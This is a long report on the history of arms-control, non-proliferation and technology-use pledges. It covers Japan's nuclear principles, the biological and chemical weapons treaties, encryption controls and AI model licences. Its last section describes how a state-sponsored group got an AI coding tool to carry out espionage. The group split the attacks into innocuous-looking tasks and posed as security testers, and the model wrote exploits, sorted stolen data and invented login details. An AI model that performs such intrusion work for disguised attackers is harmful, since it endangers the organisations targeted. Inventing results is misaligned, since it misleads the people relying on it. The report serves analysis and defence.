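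Aichi's reasoning made the limit depend on civilian use. Civil nuclear ships never became common, so the condition for relaxing the rule has never been met. Japan built only one, the *Mutsu*, which leaked radiation on its first test voyage in 1974. On 1 December 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said the government's interpretation had not changed. He also said the constitution permits nuclear submarines, and the government plans to study acquiring them.

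In May 1969 the lower house of Japan's parliament resolved that the country would develop and use space only for peaceful purposes, and the government explained that "peaceful" meant non-military. This was stricter than the Outer Space Treaty, but it constrained Japan little at first because the country had not yet launched a satellite.

By the 1980s the armed forces wanted satellite communications. In February 1985 the government announced that they could use the kinds of satellite that were already in general civilian use, which clearly included communications satellites. The resolution's wording stayed the same, but the armed forces could now use any new kind of satellite once it came into general civilian use.

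In August 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan, and within months the Japanese cabinet decided to build its own reconnaissance satellites. Officials called them information-gathering satellites and gave them disaster relief as a second task. Companies were about to start selling detailed satellite images, which helped the government argue that such satellites were ordinary technology. The first two were launched in 2003.

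Parliament replaced the old interpretation in the Basic Space Law of May 2008. The law requires Japan to follow the Outer Space Treaty and its constitution's pacifist principles, but it also makes national security one of the purposes of space policy. Japan could now openly operate defensive military satellites, and it had in effect adopted the "non-aggressive" reading that the United States had presented to the United Nations in 1962.

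Japan reinterpreted its 1969 pledge for more than twenty years and then publicly withdrew it. The withdrawal was more honest, because legislators debated and voted on it. The pledge fared differently from the atomic energy act partly because a resolution does not bind a cabinet as a statute does. But the 1965 and 1985 decisions suggest that technology mattered more, since civilians and armed forces came to want the same satellites, while hardly any shipping company wanted reactors for its ships.

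### The three non-nuclear principles

In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed these three principles in 1971 and has confirmed them several times since, but it has never made them law.

Japan has kept the first two principles, but it secretly compromised the third while Sato was still in office. In November 1969 he signed a confidential minute with President Nixon that accepted the return of American nuclear weapons to Okinawa in an emergency. In 2010 a foreign ministry panel also confirmed a tacit Cold War understanding that let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports. Sato had coupled his principles with reliance on American nuclear protection. The alliance reduced Japan's need for its own bomb but also created pressure to admit American nuclear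 weapons.

The United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines in the early 1990s, so for years the third principle placed little burden on either ally, but that may change. Lu (2026) points out in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for China's state news agency, that the United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, and that some of these vessels would probably need to visit Japanese ports.

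Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, argued against the third principle before she took office in October 2025. The following month an opposition leader, Tetsuo Saito, urged her in parliament to drop any review (Jiji Press' *Japan May Consider Review of 3 Nonnuclear Principles*). In Hiroshima on 6 August 2026 she said her government "firmly maintains as a policy direction" all three principles, but she would not say whether it would keep them in the revision of the national security strategy due by the end of the year (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*). On 14 October she told parliament there was still room to discuss the wording.

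In November the leading proposal was to keep the principles but add an exception for emergencies, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026), citing unnamed sources quoted by Japan's Kyodo News. An expert panel's draft also called for keeping the "basic philosophy" of the principles, which leaves the third principle uncertain. The cabinet had not announced a decision by the start of December.

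Lu calls the proposed change a step towards a nuclear-armed Japan. The Japanese disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki is also worried by the plan, but his newsletter article *非核三原則と原潜* (2026) gives a narrower account of it. He writes that Takaichi has ruled out both a Japanese bomb and sharing American ones, so the remaining question is port calls by American ships. He also quotes Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, who told parliament in March 2010 that if Japan's safety ever depended on a temporary visit by nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to stake its existence on the decision and explain it to the public. Takaichi has repeatedly said that she follows this answer.

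An emergency exception would therefore put in writing a possibility that Japanese governments have acknowledged since 2010. It would still weaken the promise, because a future cabinet could cite an approved policy instead of defending a breach. The cabinet can adopt the exception without a parliamentary vote because the principles are not a statute.

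## The biological and chemical weapons treaties since 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in January 1993. The Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of such weapons, but the two conventions also forbid members to develop, make or keep them. Under both, whether a biological agent or chemical is banned depends on its intended purpose. The chemical treaty has a permanent inspectorate, the OPCW, while the biological treaty has no inspectors.

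Comparing the biological and chemical weapons treaties is useful but imperfect, because a germ laboratory is easier to hide than a chemical factory, and governments finished the chemical treaty after the Cold War, when they were more willing to accept foreign inspectors.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | March 1975 | April 1997 |
| Key phrase | "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention" |
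| Lists of substances | None | Three schedules, which direct inspections |
| Declarations | Yearly reports that nobody checks | Compulsory, with checks by inspectors |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits, and challenge inspections on request |
| Complaints | To the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto | To the OPCW's members, who can pass grave cases to the UN |

### Why the drafters chose purpose over a list

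"Prophylactic" means preventing disease. Making an anthrax vaccine requires anthrax bacteria, so a treaty that banned the bacteria outright would also have banned the vaccine. Chemicals posed the same problem on a larger scale, since factories make plastics using phosgene, a gas that killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War.

Both treaties ban substances by purpose because a short list that spared industry would have left out those with industrial uses. It would also have left out any that a government had kept secret or that nobody had discovered, so a cheat would have known which kinds of substances to work on. The biological treaty also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes laboratory copies of natural poisons.

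The chemical weapons treaty covers even poisons that its schedules don't list, as a recent case shows. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. Russia denies killing him. Chemists had studied epibatidine as a possible painkiller, and it is not on any of the treaty's schedules. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) states that this makes no difference. Any chemical that someone uses to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

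Such broad wording can also cover too much. American prosecutors charged a Pennsylvania woman under the law that implements the chemical treaty after she spread irritating chemicals on the car, letterbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim burned her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault.

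### A ban that nobody could check

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before the treaty opened for signature, and ordered the destruction of American stocks. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable in battle, and they saw little sense in developing a cheap weapon that weaker countries could copy. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

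A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped this provision from the final text, which lets a member complain only to the Security Council. Western governments accepted the omission partly because they thought the weapons had little military value, so cheating would bring little benefit. This was a reasonable view of American interests, but Soviet leaders judged their own differently.

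### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, with the United States and Britain. In the early 1970s its leaders approved a large expansion of their germ weapons programme, after the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others argued that molecular biology could produce new kinds of weapon. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the expansion in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

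Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation the government created in 1974. It appeared to be a civilian body that ran institutes and factories for vaccines and other medical products. Some of these products were real, which made the cover harder to disprove. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in 1980. The KGB took hospital records, and outside scientists disagreed about the cause for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, found the meat explanation plausible after Soviet doctors presented their evidence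 in 1988.

Meselson changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992. The researchers interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that began at the military laboratory and ran south, and sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. If bad meat had caused the outbreak, the victims would have been scattered according to where they shopped. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) reported at least 66 deaths. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria.

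The outbreak exposed one laboratory, and defectors later revealed the whole programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment and test chambers that seemed to go well beyond the needs of medical research, but their hosts denied making weapons and refused to answer some questions. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, had believed that the United States was also violating the treaty. He visited American sites in December 1991, found no weapons programme, and defected the next year.

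Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme in early 1992 and banned further work that April. In May he told a newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia's declaration to the United Nations that year gave few details, but it admitted to an offensive programme that had lasted from 1946 until March 1992, including the treaty's first 17 years. Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to military laboratories too, but these never took place. The American government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

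This is the clearest and largest secret breach in the record so far. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to detect it to the treaty's lack of verification and its reliance on states to report on themselves. That is fair, but the 1991 visits suggest that ordinary inspections would not have settled the matter quickly. Pasechnik had already told the visitors what to look for, and they still left without an admission.

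### Asilomar

In July 1974, a few months after the Soviet government created Biopreparat, the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had assessed the danger. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms, and Berg's group worried that a modified bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and spread.

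About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The riskiest experiments would need special laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding.

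Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had kept to the pause. This promise was easier to keep than most promises in the earlier cases because the people who made it did the experiments themselves and would have been the first to fall ill if something had gone wrong. The pause also lasted less than a year, and after that the researchers' main funder enforced the rules.

The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, along with the ethics of altering human genes. They wanted practical answers about laboratory safety, and a debate about the arms race would probably have taken up the whole meeting. But Soviet scientists attended, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month later. The Asilomar rules could not have constrained Biopreparat, because they governed only how safely people worked with an organism. A weapons laboratory could follow all of them, and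 had good reason to, since a leak could kill people nearby, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did.

### Why the inspection protocol collapsed

After the Soviet admission, many governments wanted to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty. From 1995 they negotiated a legally binding protocol, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required members to declare defence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to some of these sites and could have investigated suspected breaches elsewhere.

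Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but this method doesn't work for bacteria. Because bacteria multiply, even an honest laboratory's records can be wrong within a week. The draft therefore relied on inspectors looking around, asking questions and judging whether what they saw fit the site's stated purpose.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that further changes could not save it. He had three main objections:

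- The protocol would not catch cheats. A government could work in a small undeclared building, and a clean report on its declared sites would create false confidence.
- Visits could expose American defences against germ weapons, as well as the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies.
- Some governments hoped to use the protocol to weaken controls on exporting sensitive equipment.

Supporters replied that they had never promised that cheating would always be detected. They wanted to make it riskier and more expensive, and they thought that the people running a large programme would struggle to give consistent accounts over repeated visits. The draft let hosts cover sensitive equipment and limit what visitors saw. The United States had asked for several of these limits, so other negotiators were annoyed when it called the result too weak.

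Iraq provides some evidence for the supporters. In 1995 UN inspectors established that it had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and Iraq then admitted that it had run a germ weapons programme. The inspectors had in effect applied the treaty's test of whether a quantity had a peaceful justification. But they had spent four years in the country with powers that the Security Council had imposed after a war and that no government would have accepted in a voluntary protocol.

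The American objection was strongest for a small hidden laboratory and weakest for something the size of Biopreparat, which operated from known institutes with thousands of staff. The worry about defence secrets was genuine, but it looked worse within weeks, when the New York Times reported in September 2001 that American agencies had secretly built a small test plant and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the work was defensive and they had used no dangerous germs. The treaty permits "protective" purposes, so the work may well have been lawful, but other countries had no way to check.

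The negotiations never resumed. Only the United States openly rejected the whole approach, but China, Iran, Russia and others had also resisted parts of the draft, and some were probably relieved to let the United States take the blame.

### The talks in December 2026

Governments put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and made only modest progress in February 2026, according to *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) by CBW Events, a service that reports on these meetings. The group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

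By the end of the next session, in August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, formally or informally (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). But each part is provisional until governments accept the whole report, and the chair had set aside some of the hardest questions, such as when decisions need consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

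The draft would not create inspectors, even if members adopted all of it in December. It would set up two bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to encourage cooperation, and it describes what later discussions of verification might cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that the process could implode without an agreement. A conference of all the members is due in 2027.

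Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, argues that critics who call the treaty weak overlook that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared fifty years ago. He gives the treaty much of the credit, but this claim is hard to test because there are no inspectors. It would be equally hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of the military drawbacks Nixon's advisers saw in 1969.

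### How chemical inspections work

Chemical companies made the Chemical Weapons Convention much easier to write. Industry associations helped design the inspections, and firms opened their plants for trial visits. The companies wanted to protect trade secrets as much as drug companies later did, but they also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, each with a different level of scrutiny. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could help someone make a weapon but also have modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Inspectors may also visit large plants that make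 many unlisted organic chemicals, since some could switch to making chemicals for weapons. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but the treaty still bans its use as a weapon.

Each government declares its relevant plants and what they make, use, import or export. Inspectors then visit some of the plants, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and may take samples to confirm that a plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The 2027 budget pays for 241 industry inspections. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain welcomed this number as a return to an earlier level. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so inspectors will not visit most of them that year.

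Routine visits begin with what a government has declared, a weakness they share with nuclear inspections in Iraq before 1991. The drafters added the challenge inspection to deal with this. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 governments, vote against it within 12 hours. The host can protect secrets by covering equipment or restricting access to some rooms, but it must then find another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

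No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Some diplomats say the threat is enough to deter cheating, which is possible but cannot be confirmed. Governments also have good reasons to hesitate. A request is a public accusation, and the accused government might accuse the requester in return. It also has some days to clean up before inspectors get inside, and if they find nothing, the result will embarrass the accuser and make even a guilty government look innocent. Inspections in Antarctica avoid much of this trouble because governments carry them out regularly, at the stations of friends as well as rivals. The longer members go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem.

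### What the inspectors destroyed

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last remaining chemical weapons declared by any member of the treaty. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents from eight countries. Russia and the United States had owned most of these agents, and both had missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012. The delays came mainly from cost, safety and local opposition, and the OPCW could monitor the remaining stocks in the meantime.

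Chemical shells and bombs that armies abandoned in other countries are a separate problem. Japanese forces left many in China during the Second World War. China says Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them, and the latest plan expires in 2027, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The total also depends on the word "declared". It contains about 1,300 tonnes from Syria, which had more.

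### Syria

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility but joined the chemical treaty within weeks to avoid American air strikes. Ships took Syria's declared chemicals abroad in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities (OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026)).

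Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. At first the OPCW could establish only whether an attack had taken place. A joint team with the United Nations named those responsible for several attacks, until a Russian veto ended its mandate in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before.

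Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration from the start. Since 2014 they have raised 26 specific problems with it, and by May 2026 they had resolved seven. But they needed the government's cooperation to find what was missing, and the government's ally Russia could veto action by the Security Council.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons sites, and the OPCW now has information on more than 100 other possible ones. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian munitions destroyed since 2014 (RTHK's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026)). The OPCW's members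 had restored Syria's rights by October.

Even a willing government may be unable to give inspectors a full account of its weapons. Inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, and learned on arrival that the cylinders were missing. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. The team found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect the country's declaration ever to be completely accurate.

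Inspection did not stop Syria from secretly breaking its pledge while inspectors were working in the country, but it helped. Assad lost most of his nerve agent in 2014, and most later attacks used chlorine, which is much less deadly. The inspectors also knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete, whereas members of the biological treaty had learned about Biopreparat mainly from defectors.

### Novichok and the limits of the schedules

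Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in September 2017, with inspectors watching. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of it. Britain blames Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies involvement.

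Russia had never declared any Novichok, and the treaty's schedules did not list it. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the programme in September 1992, just after governments finished negotiating the treaty and before it opened for signature, but Western officials had preferred not to publicise the chemistry. Listing a substance helps inspectors look for it, but also shows everyone else that it works as a weapon.

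The attack still broke the treaty, because the purpose-based ban covers unlisted chemicals. In November 2019 members nonetheless added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the schedules. Russia supported the change and proposed some of the additions. The listing required governments to declare any stocks and accept inspections of them, and it gave prosecutors and customs officers a clear reference.

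The additions took effect in June 2020. That August, Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW's laboratories found that his samples contained a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

OPCW experts have confirmed tear gas in several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. The treaty forbids using riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, and each side accuses the other of doing so. A Ukrainian investigation concluded in November 2026 that Russian forces were using such agents, and Britain endorsed its findings. The OPCW itself has not said who was responsible, because the 2018 decision gave it a standing mandate to identify attackers only in Syria.

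### Software that can design toxic chemicals

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, ran for a Swiss conference on new technologies and weapons. The company used a machine-learning model to propose molecules that might become medicines, and normally set it to avoid toxic ones. For the experiment, its researchers set the model to favour toxic ones instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents and others that the model predicted would be more toxic.

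The researchers made none of the molecules. Software of this kind makes mistakes, so an unknown number of the 40,000 would probably have been harmless, unstable or impossible to make. Someone who wanted a weapon would still need ingredients, equipment and skill, and suppliers and inspectors watch for some of these. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon with the software. The researchers were worried because they had needed to change so little, and because they had never considered this misuse in years of similar work.

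The treaty bans chemicals by purpose, so it would cover any of these molecules that someone made as a poison. But its inspectors, declarations and export checks depend much more on the schedules, which are lists of chemicals. Members have changed the schedules only once and cannot add thousands of predicted molecules to them.

The OPCW has since studied AI both as a threat and as a tool for its own work. It held a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024, and a working group of its scientific advisers started in January 2025. At the members' meeting in November 2025, Kiyaei and Roul urged governments to act before the threats from AI developed further (*Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025).

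The advisers' report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), came out in March 2026 and covers software that predicts the properties of molecules, laboratories that people can run remotely, the reliability of data, and simulation for training. The group also considered which signs might reveal misuse. Britain wants members to decide how inspections should change before they review the treaty in 2028.

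## Use restrictions on software and AI models since the 1990s

Copying a program leaves the original in place, so an audit of the owner's stock would not reveal the loss, whereas a nuclear inspector can check a plant for missing plutonium. Anyone with one copy can make a thousand more at almost no cost and without the supplier's help. Suppliers also lose the leverage that comes from repeat deliveries. Canada could at least stop sending India reactor fuel after India's 1974 nuclear test, but a program keeps working without new deliveries, even if its author objects to how it is used.

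### American encryption controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try them all in 18 minutes, but it would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and far longer than the age of the universe for a 128-bit one.

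At the start of the 1990s, American law treated nearly all encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which generally allowed commercial products with 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could sometimes get stronger products. People inside the United States could use any encryption. The rules limited the strength of exported encryption rather than its purpose because the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to be able to read messages on any subject.

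In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting e-mail and files. Copies soon appeared abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. The next year PGP's supporters printed its source code in books, which the export rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

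In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, a chip for telephones that would give the public strong encryption the government could still unlock. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access.

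Officials then used export licences to promote the same idea. From late 1996 a company could export products with 56-bit encryption if it promised to develop a way of recovering keys within two years. The government dropped that condition in September 1998. By then 56-bit encryption was no longer very strong, since a private group had built a machine that summer for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

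The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to non-government customers. Companies still had to submit products for a technical review and could not sell to seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism.

By then, the government faced several pressures to loosen its export rules. Foreign firms were selling strong encryption, online shopping and banking depended on it, and American companies were lobbying Congress for the change. The rules were also being challenged in court. Judges disagreed about whether source code counts as speech, but in May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

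In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) concludes that US export controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But motivated users could still get it, probably including those who most worried the intelligence agencies. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The government also lost the trust of many programmers. Americans got weaker encryption too, partly because companies found it impractical to make separate versions for home and abroad.

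Some of that weakness outlasted the rules. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and in 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using them. Vermeer advises caution about copying this approach for AI. That seems right given what is known, but the evidence is lopsided because lost sales and security flaws are public, while whatever the NSA learned from weakly encrypted messages is mostly secret.

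### "Good, not Evil"

Private software authors had even fewer means of control than the government, but they could write conditions into their licences. The American programmer Douglas Crockford popularised JSON, a simple format for exchanging data between computers. In 2002 he released software for handling it under a licence reproduced in SPDX's *JSON License*. Anyone could copy, change or sell the software, subject to this condition: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The condition covered Crockford's programs but not the format itself.

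Heather Meeker, a licensing lawyer, wrote in *Good and not Evil* (2019) that her clients had been asking for years what to do about the clause. The licence did not define "good" or "evil", so a company could not tell whether it was complying, let alone whether its customers were. The clause fails this report's test for pledges because no outsider could check whether it was being followed.

Projects that distribute free software were stricter. In *Re* (Debian, 2012), a mailing-list thread from a project that publishes a version of the Linux operating system, one developer called the clause a joke and proposed declaring that using Debian was by definition not evil. Another replied that Debian's legal mailing list had discussed the licence repeatedly and always judged it non-free. Google's code-hosting service had also refused the licence. Fedora, another Linux project, does not allow it either,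 according to Izdebski (2019). The Apache Software Foundation accepted JSON-licensed code for about eight years before stopping in 2016.

Crockford made exceptions. He recalled in a talk that, after IBM's lawyers asked, he gave the company permission for "its customers, partners, and minions" to use one of his programs for evil. Bourg (2014) explains in *Bug#721072* that Crockford released a version under Apache's standard licence in 2006 so that an Apache project could include it.

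These projects objected to more than vague wording. The Open Source Definition, a widely used standard for software licences, forbids any restriction on fields of use, such as business or genetic research. One aim was to stop authors from shutting out commercial users. Another was practical. A Linux distribution combines thousands of programs by different authors, and if each author could add moral conditions, one might exclude armies and another abortion clinics or meat producers, and a user would have to satisfy them all. The JSON clause also conflicts with the GNU General Public License, which covers much free software and does not let people add restrictions of this kind. *JSON code is not compatible with GPL*, a bug report for the map editor JOSM, raised this problem.

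The rule against use restrictions has a moral drawback. The free-software developer mjg59 (2019) argued that authors may reasonably be appalled when governments use their code for mass surveillance, detention or even genocide. But he also criticised the JSON clause as vague. In practice the clause mostly troubled people who were careful enough to read licences, and it was unlikely to deter a secret police force.

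### Licences for AI models

Responsible AI licences replace "good" and "evil" with a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, an international research collaboration, used one in July 2022 for its language model BLOOM. Its licence forbids uses such as impersonating people without their consent, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion under a similar licence that August.

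The licences require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to include the same restrictions in their own terms. Some restrictions are fairly easy to check, such as a ban on passing off machine-written text as human, but others depend on the user's intention, such as a ban on generating false information in order to harm someone. Because the licences restrict what the model may be used for, they do not meet the Open Source Definition.

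Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimate that about 40,000 collections of software and models carried licences with use restrictions by the end of 2023. There is very little evidence that these restrictions are enforced, and no court is known to have ruled against someone for breaking one.

A developer who sued over a breach of use restrictions would have some legal precedent. In 2008 an American appeals court held that the author of free model-railway software could use copyright law against a company that ignored his licence conditions. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's parameters, which are numbers produced by an automated training process. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. The developer would also have to find out about the breach, and people who run a model on their own computers don't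 have to tell anyone how they use it.

### Llama and China's army

Meta released its Llama models with downloadable weights and an acceptable use policy that prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". GZERO Media notes that, because of such rules, some open-source advocates deny that Llama is open source.

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The researchers had trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogues so it could help with intelligence and operational decisions, and they hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command. Reuters reporters Pomfret and Pang (2024) revealed the work that November in *Chinese researchers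 develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's*.

Two researchers at a state aircraft company with ties to the army described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming electronic systems in the air. Another paper described using Llama to help the police process data.

Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogues a "drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most large models. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that ChatBIT was very capable, but it isn't conclusive, because further training builds on the original training and usually needs far less data. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

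The papers are therefore good evidence that researchers ignored the restriction, but weak evidence that China's army gained much. Meta had no technical way to stop them, a problem with open models that RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, also notes. Users can even undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a Llama 2 model of the same size for less than $200.

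On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It later extended the permission to several allied governments. Other AI companies were relaxing their military bans at about the same time. The story may not have caused Meta's decision, since the company had already lined up contractors. But the result was awkward, because Meta had openly lifted its ban for the United States and its allies while keeping it, on paper, for China's army, which already had the model.

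### A spying campaign on a hosted model

The American company Anthropic hosts its Claude models rather than releasing their weights. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

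The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets. Their software then divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. This persuaded Claude to find weaknesses, write code to exploit them, and copy and sort stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps. Claude also made things up, including login details that did not work.

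Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it identified them, and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. But a handful of intrusions had already succeeded, and the operators appear to have passed their access to other teams. Closing a Claude account would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

Outside researchers questioned several parts of this account:

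- Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let others look for the same attackers. He also thought the techniques were ordinary ones that existing tools could detect (CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).
- Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, wanted to know which tasks AI had really speeded up and how often people had stepped in.
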